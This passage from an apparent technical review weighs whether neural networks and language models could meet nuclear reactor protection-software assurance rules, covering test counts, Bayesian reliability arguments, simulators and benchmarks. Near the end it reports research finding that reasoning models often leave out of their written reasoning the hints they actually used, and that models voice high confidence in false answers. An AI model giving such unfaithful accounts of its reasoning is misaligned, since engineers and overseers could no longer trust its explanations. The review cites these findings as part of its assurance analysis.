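The further training had raised the model's average score, which measures how closely the wording of its answers matches reference answers, from 0.027 to 0.150. Switching off all six neurons reduced the score to 0.139. The six therefore accounted for about 9 per cent of the improvement, and switching off most of them individually made no statistically significant difference. Lee presents the method as a path towards nuclear-grade assurance, but also notes that the score does not capture factual accuracy. An inspector of conventional code can point to the line that trips the reactor and show that without it the trip does not occur. Showing that six neurons slightly affect the wording of answers is much weaker evidence. The gap seems to be due to the limits of current methods, since every weight is available for study, but it would be rash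 to predict when better methods will close it.

### Timing, simplicity and coverage

Protection software must always finish its work on time. The Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software therefore requires code to run in a fixed sequence as far as possible, and forbids programs to request extra memory while running. ONR also wants a declared maximum number of repetitions for every loop. With these restrictions, engineers can calculate the longest time the program could take.

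A neural network of fixed size carries out the same multiplications for every input, so its timing can be easier to predict than that of a program whose steps depend on the input. A language model's answers vary in length, but a limit on the number of tokens puts an upper bound on its running time, at the risk of cutting off the answer. Engineers can also make the output repeatable by removing deliberate randomness, fixing the software and hardware, and controlling the order of calculations. One remaining obstacle is that regulators prefer fixed-point arithmetic, which works like whole numbers with an agreed decimal place, while large models usually use floating-point. Developers can convert many networks to fixed-point, with some loss of accuracy. Engineers could solve most of these problems now.

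Repeatability has limited value if nobody can predict the output for a new input. The usual remedy is to keep the software simple. ONR asks suppliers to justify using a computer at all, to divide the program into modules that each have one clear function, and ideally to pass no more than four parameters to a subroutine. A reviewer can then understand each piece separately.

The Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software defines software to include all data that determine the calculations. Under that definition, a developer could not call a language model simple on the grounds that the program running it is short and its billions of learned numbers are only data. Reading the 32 billion parameters of Nuclearn's Gamma2 at one per second would take about a thousand years, and the reader would learn almost nothing, because a parameter has little meaning by itself. A large model cannot be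 made simple without losing abilities that depend on its size, though small networks for narrow tasks might still count as simple.

Structural coverage measures how much of a program the tests have exercised. ONR expects tests to run every line of code at least once. For classes 1 and 2, tests should also cover every branch, meaning each outcome of a decision. Class 1 tests should also cover the paths formed by combinations of branches. Ten independent yes-or-no decisions in a row have 20 branches but 1,024 paths, which is another reason to keep programs simple.

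Line coverage is far too easy to achieve for a neural network. A single input can run nearly every line of the program, so one test might achieve almost full coverage but show nothing about the network's answers to other inputs. Covering every path is far too hard. In a common type of network, each neuron outputs zero when its input is negative, which amounts to a yes-or-no decision, so a network with only 300 such neurons could have up to $2^{300}$ combinations, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$. Researchers have proposed instead measuring which neurons the tests activate, but an active neuron does not correspond to a case that anyone specified.

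Test coverage matters because it supports conclusions about untested inputs. Testers of conventional code concentrate on boundaries, such as water levels just above and below 20 per cent, because they can see from the code that its behaviour does not change between them. Adelard points out that testers of AI may be unable to find the boundaries, and that models can fail far from them. The conventional definition of coverage therefore cannot be applied to a large network. A proof about every input in a given range could still serve the same purpose, and such proofs are possible today for small networks and simple properties.

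### Tools, independent checks and configuration control

Safety software also depends on the programs that produce it. A compiler translates readable source code into machine code, and a faulty one could put the same mistake into every channel. ONR expects suppliers to validate the compiler, use one version throughout and retest the software if a new version changes the machine code. The Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software normally accepts a translation tool's unreviewed output only with evidence that the tool rejects invalid input and preserves the meaning of valid input.

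Training a model is also a kind of translation, from data into weights. But a set of examples has no single correct translation into a network, so even in principle no one could show that the training program had preserved the examples' meaning. The licensee would have to verify the trained model itself. Engineers could qualify the software that runs the model by existing methods, though the libraries and processors that large models use would make this expensive.

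The same rules matter for a more likely use of generative AI, which is writing or testing conventional safety code. Adelard expects commercial products to contain more and more code written by LLMs. A supplier could treat the model as an unqualified author and put its code through the full set of reviews, analysis and tests. This is probably the easiest way for generative AI to contribute to a protection system, because the finished program would contain no model. But it creates a new risk of common-cause failure. ONR's definition of software diversity includes the design, the supporting tools and the staff, so two programs from separate teams would be less diverse if both teams had used the same model.

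Independent verification depends partly on access. ONR expects reasonable efforts to obtain source code for every class of system, but the owner of a commercial language model may refuse to release its weights or fully describe its training data. No technical principle prevents a licensee from avoiding the problem of withheld weights by using an open-weight model, which anyone can download, or by negotiating a contract that gives inspectors access.

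Even with access, the team would have fewer useful techniques than it has for ordinary code. For example, static analysis could show that the program running the model will not crash or divide by zero, but not that the model's answers are right. Adelard concludes that checking the trained model itself often amounts to testing it as a black box. This is again a gap in method, and better analytical tools could narrow it.

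Configuration control means knowing exactly which version of everything is in use. A model kept on the plant's own computers fits this practice well because engineers can store the weights as a file, calculate a digital fingerprint and confirm before each start that nothing has changed. A model on a vendor's server fits only if the vendor guarantees that it will stay the same. Working out the effect of a deliberate change is harder. In modular code, engineers can often show that an alteration affects only certain functions and retest those. But Adelard warns that even the order of the training data can significantly affect a model, so any retraining is likely to require complete revalidation.

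### What would count as equivalent evidence

One could reasonably object that these requirements suit hand-written code, and that regulators should accept different evidence for a different technology. Coding rules and coverage targets do not measure reliability directly. The link between following IEC 60880 and failing once in 10,000 demands rests largely on expert judgement, and ONR cites IEC 61513 for the view that software reliability is usually a qualitative measure. It would be unreasonable to require a neural network to satisfy a rule about nested loops for its own sake.

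ONR lets licensees depart from its preferred standards if they justify any departure and show that the system still meets its safety objectives. The Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software also accepts that other practices may sometimes suffice, but warns that they could be difficult to justify.

"Smart" instruments show how substitution works in practice. These are commercial sensors, relays and similar devices with a microprocessor inside, and few of their makers followed nuclear standards. British licensees assess them against IEC 61508 instead. If a maker's records have gaps, the licensee can carry out compensating work aimed at those gaps. At class 3, ONR may accept a device without seeing its source code if other evidence, such as extra testing, is broad enough. However, this argument relies on the device doing little and its user being unable to add functions. A small, fixed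 network inside a sensor might qualify on similar terms, but a general language model would not be limited in these ways.

Equivalent evidence would have to support the same claim about the same function. If static analysis helps to justify a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 during accidents, its replacement must help to justify that rate in those conditions. A high average score on exam questions cannot do this, because the questions may include few accidents and the average can hide a whole class of errors. The new evidence must also come from a method with a known ability to find faults. ONR asks for an especially thorough demonstration of any unproven technique before a licensee relies on it. One way to demonstrate a method of inspecting neural networks would be to plant known faults in trial models and have an outside team count how many the method detects. A second language model's check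 of the first would be weak evidence unless someone had shown that the two rarely make the same mistakes.

Adelard does not think the necessary methods exist yet. It judges it "currently infeasible" for an AI component to be as reliable as conventional software, and considers the obstacles effectively insurmountable with present technology except in the simplest applications. It does allow for another argument, based on the British requirement to reduce risks to as low as reasonably practicable. An AI system might remove more risk than it adds, for instance by keeping workers away from radiation, if the surrounding system could tolerate or catch its errors. That argument could justify using a model without showing that the model is reliable, but it would be hard to apply to a protection system, which the plant needs when other things have failed.

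### How long programmable logic took

The nearest precedent is the field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip that engineers configure after manufacture. They describe its circuits in a specialised language, and software tools convert the description into a configuration. Like a neural network, an FPGA did not fit neatly into the rules for either simple hardware or ordinary programs.

Manufacturers have sold FPGAs since the mid-1980s. In 2009, the NRC approved its first FPGA-based safety system, which controls steam and feedwater isolation at the Wolf Creek plant in Kansas. In 2012, the IEC published IEC 62566, its standard for using these chips in category A functions. The approval and the standard came about a quarter of a century after the chips went on sale, although a lack of demand probably caused part of the delay.

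Reactor protection systems were equally slow to adopt ordinary computers. Arkansas Nuclear One began using them to calculate some trip conditions in the late 1970s, but the NRC did not approve a fully digital replacement for an operating US plant's protection system until 2010, at Oconee in South Carolina. In 1994, European regulators set up the group that became the Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software. They published their first full consensus in 2000 and are still revising it. The regulators note that deficiencies in several nuclear software projects caused costly delays.

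Established companies found the British requirements demanding too. *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2008), an earlier issue of ONR's guide, already contained the two-part demonstration. EDF and AREVA (2012), seeking approval for the UK EPR reactor design, first issued their chapter on control systems in January 2008 and added a section on the two-part demonstration in March 2011. The British version also gained a backup protection system that did not use computers.

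Regulators accepted programmable logic largely because inspectors could treat it as software. ONR applies the same procedure to FPGAs as to conventional programs, since engineers can read the circuit description, simulate it and trace it to requirements. A neural network could run on an FPGA already approved for nuclear use, but that approval would not make the network's weights any easier to understand.

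## How much testing a reliability claim needs

Inspectors cannot read a large network's weights as they read code, so a licensee would have to rely more on testing to make its case. A short formula gives the number of tests that a reliability claim needs. For a reactor protection function, that number is large but achievable if four assumptions hold, but all four are harder to justify for a language model.

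### Counting tests without a failure

Suppose a licensee wants to show that a system's pfd is no worse than some value $p$. If the pfd were exactly $p$, the system would pass one test with probability $1-p$, and $n$ independent tests in a row with probability $(1-p)^n$. The tester chooses $n$ to make this probability small, so that a system this bad would probably fail at least once. For a confidence level $C$, the condition is $(1-p)^n = 1-C$, and taking logarithms gives

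$$n=\frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

For 95 per cent confidence, the calculation uses $\ln 0.05$, which is about −3.0. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is very close to $-p$, so the number of tests needed is roughly $3/p$.

| pfd to show | No failures, 95% confidence | One failure, 95% confidence | No failures, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 tests | 470 | 460 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 4,600 |
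| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 | 46,000 |

The bottom row shows the best claim ONR normally accepts for one computer system. Confidence of 95 per cent means that a system with a pfd of 1 in 10,000 or worse has at most a 5 per cent chance of passing. But a system with a true pfd of 1 in 20,000, twice as good as the claim, has only a 22 per cent chance of getting through all 30,000 tests without a failure, and one ten times as good as the claim has a 74 per cent chance. A supplier therefore needs a system much better than the claim to have a good chance of passing.

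A single failure raises the number of tests required from 30,000 to 47,000, because a bad system could then pass with one failure as well as with none. The tester should choose the longer test in advance. If the tester instead plans to run 30,000 tests and extend the run only if a failure occurs, a system with a pfd of 1 in 10,000 has nearly an 8 per cent chance of acceptance. Few regulators would let a licensee leave a known fault in place anyway, and a repaired system counts as a new one, so its testing must start again from zero.

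Ordinary plant operation cannot produce this many demands. If all 94 US reactors had the same protection system and each tripped once a year, they would take 32 years to accumulate 3,000 demands and about 320 years to accumulate 30,000. Testers therefore have to simulate the demands.

A control system that runs continuously has no separate demands to count, so engineers state a failure rate per hour instead. If failures arrive at random at a constant rate $\lambda$, the chance of running for $t$ hours without one is $e^{-\lambda t}$, so showing with confidence $C$ that the rate is no higher than $\lambda$ takes $t=-\ln(1-C)/\lambda$ hours without a failure. Civil aviation aims for fewer than $10^{-9}$ catastrophic failures an hour. Showing this at 95 per cent confidence would take about $3\times10^{9}$ hours, or 340,000 years, without a failure. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation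 of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, note that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 1 in 10 chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. A reactor's normal control system can be less reliable because the protection system backs it up, but even a rate of one failure in 100,000 hours would take 34 years without a failure to demonstrate at the same confidence.

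### Where a language model strains the assumptions

The formula assumes that the tests resemble real demands, that their outcomes are independent, that someone can always tell a right response from a wrong one, and that the system stays the same. Engineers can come close to meeting these assumptions for a trip function, which has a few measured inputs and one correct action.

An operational profile is the range of situations a system will meet in service, and how often it meets each. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, uses it to write the pfd of a conventional program as a sum over all possible demands $x$:

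$$\text{pfd}=\sum_x P(x)\,F(x)$$

$P(x)$ is the share of demands that are of type $x$, and $F(x)$ is 1 if the program fails on that demand and 0 if it does not. For a model that samples its output, $F(x)$ is a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose 99 per cent of demands are familiar faults, on which a model fails once in 100,000 demands, and 1 per cent are unusual combinations, on which it fails once in 20. The probability of failure on demand (pfd) is then about 1 in 2,000, nearly all of it from the unusual combinations. If the tests include only familiar faults, the model has a 74 per cent chance of passing 30,000 tests without a failure, and the results would appear to support a pfd about one-fifth of the true value.

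Plant risk assessments estimate how often pumps stop and pipes break, so a trip function has a usable profile. Nobody has comparable figures for what a crew would type into an assistant during an accident that no plant has had. A model's accuracy can also depend on how a prompt is formatted. Zhao cites an experiment by Sclar and colleagues in which format changes that preserved a prompt's meaning moved the accuracy of an older model, LLaMA-2-13B, by up to 76 percentage points. Newer models may be less sensitive to formatting, but a tester would have to show that for the model in question.

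Testers can lose independence between tests without noticing. Suppose they make 30,000 tests by rewording each of 300 accident scenarios 100 times. If the model's success depends only on the scenario, 30,000 passes provide no more evidence than 300, which is enough to support a pfd of 1 in 100. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026) repeats identical prompts to estimate how often a model fails per response. This measures the effect of random sampling well, but the estimate applies only to those prompts.

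Conversations create further links between outcomes, because an early mistake stays in the text the model works from. The method in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) is therefore restricted to tasks that each start in a fresh session, and excludes AI agents. A useful control-room assistant would need to remember the last hour, so the method would not cover it. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), Salako and Zhao studied what a cautious assessor should conclude when tests may be correlated, and found that under some starting beliefs, more and more failure-free runs eventually reduce confidence in the reliability claim. This can happen because a very long series of successes can also be a sign that successes come in clusters, in which case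 the series provides less evidence than the same number of independent successes would.

Testers need a way to decide whether each answer is correct, which they call an oracle. For a trip function, the oracle is the specification. A diagnosis written in prose is harder to judge because it may be correct but incomplete, or correct except for one valve number. The licensee must also decide whether "I cannot tell, follow the procedure" counts as a failure. It would for a protection function, but it might be the best possible answer from an adviser. At ten minutes per answer, judging 30,000 answers would take one engineer about three years. A second model could judge faster, but if it wrongly rejected one good answer in 1,000, people would have to investigate about 30 false failures. Accepting wrong answers is more dangerous, because if the model always accepts a certain kind of plausible error,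 no number of tests will reveal that error. Zhao adds that agreement between several judges cannot expose a bias they all share.

The last assumption, that the system does not change, covers more than the model's weights. Zhao's list includes the standing instructions to the model, the sampling settings, the retrieval software, the filters and the routing of requests. If the supplier updates any of these, the count starts again from zero unless the licensee can show that the update has no effect on the answers. Freezing the model would not be enough for an assistant that searches plant documents, because its answers can also change whenever the plant revises a procedure. The licensee would need an argument that covers a stated range of document changes, and there appears to be no accepted method for making one.

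### Attempts to avoid the long test

People wanted to claim more reliability than they could test long before language models existed. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993), written for NASA, examined the usual ways of closing that gap. It gives the example of a system allowed a $10^{-9}$ probability of failure in a 10-hour flight. Observing a single failure would take an average of 1.14 million years with one copy running, and still 114 years with 10,000 copies.

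Running tests faster than real time helps if demands are rare. Butler and Finelli calculate that if the system received an input only once a day, and each test took a tenth of a second, the same demonstration would take 1.3 years. They dismiss this for aircraft, whose flight controls process ten or more inputs a second, and they warn that checking an answer often takes longer than producing it. A reactor protection system, however, does face rare demands, and its target of 1 in 10,000 is far less strict. The "infeasibility" in their title would therefore apply to testing a model that controlled equipment continuously with no backup, but it does not rule out testing a nuclear claim.

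Another approach is to test, repair each fault, and extrapolate the improvement. In one program that Butler and Finelli discuss, the failure probability per input fell from 98 per cent after the first repair to 0.08 per cent after the sixth. At that pace the program would need 23 repairs to reach the target, and finding the last fault alone would take about 340,000 years (the match with the earlier figure is coincidental). Littlewood and Strigini give data from a command and control system in which nearly 12 times as much testing increased the average time to the next failure less than fourfold. Frequent faults show up early, and the remaining faults are rare and slow to find. Littlewood and Strigini also point out that there is no limit to how much worse a bad repair can make a system. This warning is quite relevant to language models, since further training to correct one answer can alter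 unrelated answers.

Designers can also have several teams write separate versions of a program and combine their outputs by vote, but the benefit depends on the versions failing independently. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of a program failed together far more often than independent versions would. Measuring how often versions fail together takes as long as testing the whole system, so this method doesn't avoid the long testing it was meant to replace, whether the versions are language models or ordinary programs.

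Littlewood and Strigini showed that, starting from ignorance, the probability that a developer's next project succeeds after $n$ successes in $n$ projects is $(n+1)/(n+2)$. After ten successes, there is still about an 8 per cent chance that the eleventh product misses its target. They also showed that an observer with no other evidence who has watched a system run for $t_0$ hours without failing should give it only an even chance of running for another $t_0$ hours without failing.

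Not everyone accepts that such numbers belong in a safety argument. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back at the debate after 20 years in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and reported that some practitioners they respected considered probabilities for design faults a waste of resources and an invitation to self-delusion. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, replied that quantification is possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Littlewood and Strigini also denied others' claims that they had set a universal limit of 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000. They think the limit depends on the system and on what evidence people can collect about it. This seems right, and it is why a small network with six inputs and a general language model need separate answers.

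### Combining tests with earlier evidence

The test count leaves out everything else an assessor knows about a system. Bayesian statistics includes this knowledge through a prior, a distribution that gives a probability to each possible pfd before testing starts. Few assessors can justify a complete distribution, and one chosen for convenience may be too optimistic. With conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the few probabilities that the evidence supports, considers every prior consistent with them, and claims no more than the worst one allows. Bishop and colleagues published an early version in 2011, and Strigini, Povyakalo and Zhao are among those who extended it. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) unify many of the earlier solutions in one method. Their worst-case priors put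 all the probability for a range of values at a single point.

Suppose that reviews and analysis justify 90 per cent belief that a system's pfd is at most $q$ = 1 in 100,000, and that the assessor can say nothing about the remaining 10 per cent. The licensee wants 95 per cent confidence in a pfd of at most $p$ = 1 in 10,000. The worst prior puts the 90 per cent exactly at $q$. It puts the 10 per cent just above $p$, because an unacceptable system has the best chance of passing the tests if it is only slightly unacceptable. After $n$ tests without a failure, the confidence is

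$$\frac{0.9(1-q)^n}{0.9(1-q)^n+0.1(1-p)^n}$$

This reaches 95 per cent at about 8,300 tests, just over a quarter of the 30,000 that testing alone would need. A starting belief of 50 per cent raises the count to 32,700, and one of 1 per cent raises it to 84,000. The earlier evidence must also support a stronger claim than the one being tested. If the assessor were only 90 per cent confident that the pfd is at most 1 in 10,000, the worst-case prior would give systems that meet this limit and systems that miss it almost the same pfd, and no number of tests could tell them apart.

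Salako and Muhammad list the kinds of evidence that can justify a prior: successful operation elsewhere, components that others have analysed in detail, and the quality of the development process. Generative models have some record of operation elsewhere. Popular models have answered enormous numbers of questions, but few of those questions concerned anything like a reactor accident, and nobody recorded most of the wrong answers. A long record of document search at one plant would be better evidence, but only for claims about document search. The software that runs the network may have been analysed in detail, but the weights have not. A careful training process makes a good model more likely, but no developer has a series of models with demonstrated pfds from which to calculate even Littlewood and Strigini's 11 in 12.

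A reliability claim for conventional software can also draw on the possibility that the software has no faults at all. Littlewood and Strigini argued in 2011 that good practice and proofs are evidence for this rather than for any particular failure rate. A short trip program could plausibly be free of faults, but a language model that samples its words almost certainly is not, because wrong words nearly always keep some small probability. If the model has also answered 1 in 100 similar questions wrongly, the prior probability that its pfd is as low as 1 in 100,000 should be close to zero. Conservative Bayesian inference would then require more testing than the simple formula, and the model would almost certainly fail long before the testing was complete. But the method could considerably reduce the testing needed for a small network with one numerical output and a proof about its behaviour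 over a stated range.

### Simulator runs in place of plant experience

If plants cannot supply 30,000 demands, a simulator might supply millions. If each simulated accident takes ten seconds to compute, one machine could run 30,000 in three and a half days, and ten machines could run a million in under 12 days. A million runs without a failure would support a pfd of 1 in 330,000. Littlewood and Strigini accepted in 2011 that fast computers had made very long tests feasible, but wrote that the doubt is then about whether the test equipment and the oracle can be trusted.

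Simulation is good for finding faults, comparing two versions on identical accidents, and trying combinations of failures that nobody would risk in a real plant. Testers can also run the dangerous cases far more often than they occur, then weight the results to correct for this. Zhao notes that weighting cannot make up for situations the tests leave out.

Those omissions limit what the million runs can prove. In their 1993 paper, Littlewood and Strigini describe a cautious way to treat an assumption that may not hold, which is to suppose that the system fails whenever the assumption does. Let $\delta$ be the share of real demands for which the simulator is wrong in a way that matters, and $p_s$ the pfd in simulation. Then

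$$\text{pfd}\le(1-\delta)\,p_s+\delta$$

If $p_s$ is 1 in 330,000 and $\delta$ is 1 in 1,000, the licensee can claim a pfd of about 1 in 1,000, and running a billion tests instead of a million would hardly change it. A claim of 1 in 10,000 needs a simulator that is invalid for no more than about one real demand in 10,000. To show that, the licensee would need the evidence about rare accidents that the simulator was supposed to replace. The rule is strict, because a system may well act correctly in a situation that the simulator gets wrong, but the licensee would have to give a reason for thinking so.

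The size of $\delta$ depends on the function. A trip function takes only measurements as input, and engineers can compare simulated pressures with experiments and past events. A model that advises operators also takes in log entries, alarm messages and questions. At Three Mile Island, misleading readings and the crew's response to them were part of the accident, so a simulator for testing such a model would have to reproduce both. If another language model writes the operators' questions, the tests cover what that model predicts operators would ask. Using real crews avoids this problem, but at an hour per session and 2,000 hours a year, one training simulator would need 15 years to run 30,000 sessions.

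### Why a benchmark score is not a pfd

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions on which developers compare models. A score of 99 per cent does not establish a pfd of 1 in 100 at a plant, because the plant's mix of questions may differ from the benchmark's. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues tested GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, on two sets of reading questions and found accuracies of about 91 and 55 per cent. At those rates, it would fail on about 13 per cent of a user's tasks if nine tenths of them resembled the easier set, and on about 41 per cent if nine tenths resembled the harder set. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored about 90 and 84 per cent, so its failure rate would depend much less on the mix.

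A benchmark can overstate or understate a model's reliability in service. Benchmarks often use hard questions chosen to find weaknesses, so a model may do better in service than on the test. Zhao illustrates the difference between finding faults and measuring reliability with a study by Adams of nine large IBM software products. About a third of the faults each caused a failure only once in 5,000 years of use. Removing 100 such faults prevents one failure in 50 years, whereas removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years prevents ten over the same period.

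Scores also treat all errors alike. Of two models that score 99 per cent, one may occasionally misquote a document number while the other always misreads the signs of a stuck relief valve. Only the second model's errors would count towards a pfd for core cooling. Benchmarks are usually too short as well. A perfect score on 500 questions would support a pfd of only about 1 in 170, even if the questions matched the plant's operational profile exactly.

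## Why generative models are hard to verify, and how they score on nuclear tasks

A benchmark score combines errors with different causes. Engineers know how to remove some of these causes but can only partly remedy others. Most users first notice variation between answers to the same question, which is probably the easiest to remove.

### Varying output

Setting the temperature to zero removes the deliberate randomness of sampling, but rounding in the computer's arithmetic can still change an answer.

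Computers round after each step of a long sum, so the order of the additions can affect the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts from 1,000, each 4 disappears in the rounding and the total is 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,008 rounds to 1,010. The discrepancies in an LLM are far smaller, but they matter when two tokens have almost equal scores. If "open" scores only slightly higher than "closed", rounding can reverse their order, and the model then generates the rest of its answer from a different word.

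In September 2025 Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, explained why the order of the additions can change even when the question stays the same. Servers process requests from several users together in a batch, and the batch size affects how the software divides up its sums. The wording of an answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes the company's conclusion that the main cause is varying server load, which changes the batch size.

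The company sent one request about the physicist Richard Feynman to Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, 1,000 times at temperature zero. It received 80 different answers, a figure that Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026) repeats. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as Queens, New York, and eight gave it as New York City. Both are correct, so this difference was harmless.

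The remedy is software that adds numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. With it, all 1,000 answers were identical. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, an open-source program for running language models, built this method into a deterministic mode. Morph puts the loss of speed at about 34 per cent. A plant that runs a model on its own computers, one request at a time, may not need this software, but a plant that uses a vendor's server depends on the vendor to install it.

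Repeatable output is useful for assurance because engineers can reproduce a wrong answer and investigate it. But it does not let them predict the answer to a new question, even one that differs by a single word from a question they have tested.

### Hallucination and the option to abstain

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) explain false statements as ordinary statistical errors. A model that wrote only true statements would give true statements a high probability and false ones a low probability, so anyone could use its probabilities to tell the two apart. Writing only true statements is therefore at least as hard as telling true statements from false ones. They prove that, apart from some correction terms, a model's rate of false output is at least twice its error rate at judging an even mix of true and false statements.

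Some statements follow no pattern, so nobody can judge whether they are true without having seen them before. The paper's example is birthdays. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, the model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. Much of what a plant engineer looks up is similar. A valve's identification number cannot be worked out from physics, and it may appear once or never in the public text that developers use to train models.

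Kalai and colleagues' proof that models hallucinate covers only base models, which have been trained only to predict text and which reproduce the probabilities of that text fairly closely. Many reports of the paper said it had proved hallucination inevitable in general. Kalai and colleagues reject that claim and give the counterexample of a program that never hallucinates because it looks up a fixed set of questions in a database, does arithmetic with a calculator and otherwise replies "I don't know".

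They blame the way developers score models for much of the guessing that survives further training. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A model that guesses a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of a point, and a model that abstains has none. They propose announcing a confidence threshold $t$ in each question and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. A model with probability $p$ of being right then expects to score

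$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

if it answers, which is positive only when $p$ is greater than $t$. At a threshold of 90 per cent, a wrong answer costs nine points.

OpenAI's summary of the paper shows how much abstention can reduce errors. On a benchmark of short factual questions, its o4-mini model answered 24 per cent correctly and 75 per cent wrongly, and abstained on 1 per cent. GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22 per cent correctly and 26 per cent wrongly, and abstained on 52 per cent. o4-mini ranks slightly higher on accuracy, although it made almost three times as many errors.

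An advisory model, unlike a protection function, can abstain, provided that staff have another way to find the answer. Abstention is only as reliable as the model's estimates of its own uncertainty. With a confidence threshold of 99.99 per cent, the penalty for a wrong answer would be 9,999 points, and the model would have to distinguish answers that are 99.99 per cent likely to be right from those that are 99.9 per cent likely. Verifying that ability would take tens of thousands of answers, as would verifying any claim at that level.

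### Wording, confidence and explanations

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 90 per cent of the answers it gives a 90 per cent probability are correct. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 found that the model was well calibrated on one set of multiple-choice questions, but noticeably less so after the company trained it to be helpful. Users of an assistant rarely see these probabilities, only prose that can sound equally sure throughout.

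An easier substitute is to ask the same question in several ways and compare the answers. Lybeck, Yadav and colleagues (2025) tried this at Idaho National Laboratory in *Role of Uncertainty Quantification in the Explainability of Large Language Models*. They asked the laboratory's assistant, which uses GPT-4o, three nuclear questions, each worded three ways, and measured how similar the answers were with a cosine score based on shared words.

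The easy question was what trash racks do (they screen debris out of a plant's cooling-water intake). The three answers agreed in substance and scored between 85 and 88 per cent.

The next question asked for the Young's modulus, or stiffness, of the alloy Inconel 690. The answers were 211, 207 and 208 gigapascals. Two of them scored 95 per cent against each other because they differed only in the number, which was what the question asked for. The third scored about 63 and 65 per cent against the others, mainly because it included a sentence of advice, so the score was measuring verbosity. All three values are reasonable at room temperature, but the stiffness falls to 125.5 gigapascals at 2,000°F (about 1,090°C). No answer mentioned temperature, although the assistant named it immediately when the researchers asked which factor mattered most.

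The last question was how stress affects the time operators take to complete control-room actions. In all three answers, stress slowed operators down. Lybeck and colleagues point out that some kinds of acute stress make people act faster but with more mistakes, so all three answers were incomplete even though they agreed. The researchers had also asked all the related questions in one conversation, where later answers could draw on earlier ones. The test covered only three questions and one model, so it is an illustration and can't provide an error rate. It does show that disagreement between answers is a useful warning, while agreement is much weaker evidence that they are right.

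Asking the model how confident it is does not solve the problem. The assistant said it was "highly confident" in its answer about trash racks, which was correct, but it generated that statement in the same way as the rest of the answer. Lybeck and colleagues warn that a model can express great certainty about something false. They also easily made the assistant hallucinate by asking it for the top five publications on microreactors.

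Many models write out their reasoning, but it may leave out what led to the answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), of the AI company Anthropic, tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They put hints about the answer into questions, picked out the cases in which a model had evidently used the hint, and checked whether its written reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. Newer models may do better, but an engineer who reads that a pump's vibration trend points to a worn bearing cannot assume that the model used the trend to reach its diagnosis. The engineer can still check the claims in the explanation against the plant's own data.

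### The reactor operator examination

American reactor operators used to take a Generic Fundamentals Examination of 50 multiple-choice questions on reactor theory, components and thermodynamics, with a pass mark of 80 per cent. *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination* (Hwang, Lee and Alam, 2026) tested a language model on all 14 exams from the March sittings of 2015 to 2021, seven for each of the two main American reactor types. Three questions had been deleted from the public copies, leaving 697.

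The study used Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight Google model with 31 billion parameters that can read diagrams as well as text. It excluded the leading commercial models because many utilities are not allowed to send plant information to an outside server. The whole system ran on one workstation without a network connection.

As downloaded, the model answered 51.94 per cent of the questions correctly and passed none of the exams. Blind guessing would have scored 25 per cent. The researchers then trained it on 3,577 other questions from the NRC's question banks, each with a worked explanation, and it scored 75.61 per cent and passed four exams. When they also let the trained model search the Energy Department's training handbooks, it scored 79.77 per cent and passed eight. With search but without the extra training, it scored at most 64.56 per cent and passed none.

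A candidate with an 80 per cent chance of answering each question correctly would pass a 50-question paper 58 per cent of the time, so eight passes out of 14 is about what chance would produce at this level of knowledge. To pass 99 papers out of 100, the candidate would need to answer about 90 per cent of questions correctly, which still means getting one in ten wrong. Hwang and colleagues say nobody would call a person with the model's record reliably qualified.

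The examination also has the fault that Kalai and colleagues describe, because it scores a blank the same as a wrong answer. A model that knew 73 per cent of the answers and guessed blindly at the rest would average almost exactly 79.77 per cent. The researchers did not measure the model's confidence, so the result does not show how many of its correct answers were guesses.

Training raised the model's score on questions without figures from 47 per cent to 83 per cent in the best configuration. Its score on questions with figures fell from 71 per cent to 68 per cent, a drop small enough to be chance. The improvement did not carry over to reading diagrams, which a plant would want the model to do.

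On one boiling-water paper from 2015, the untrained model scored about 4 points below its own average for that reactor type, and the best trained version scored 11 points below its average. Hwang and colleagues think the training questions covered that paper's topics poorly. They add that a deployed assistant would not show lower confidence on such topics, which is plausible, but they had no confidence measurements to support it.

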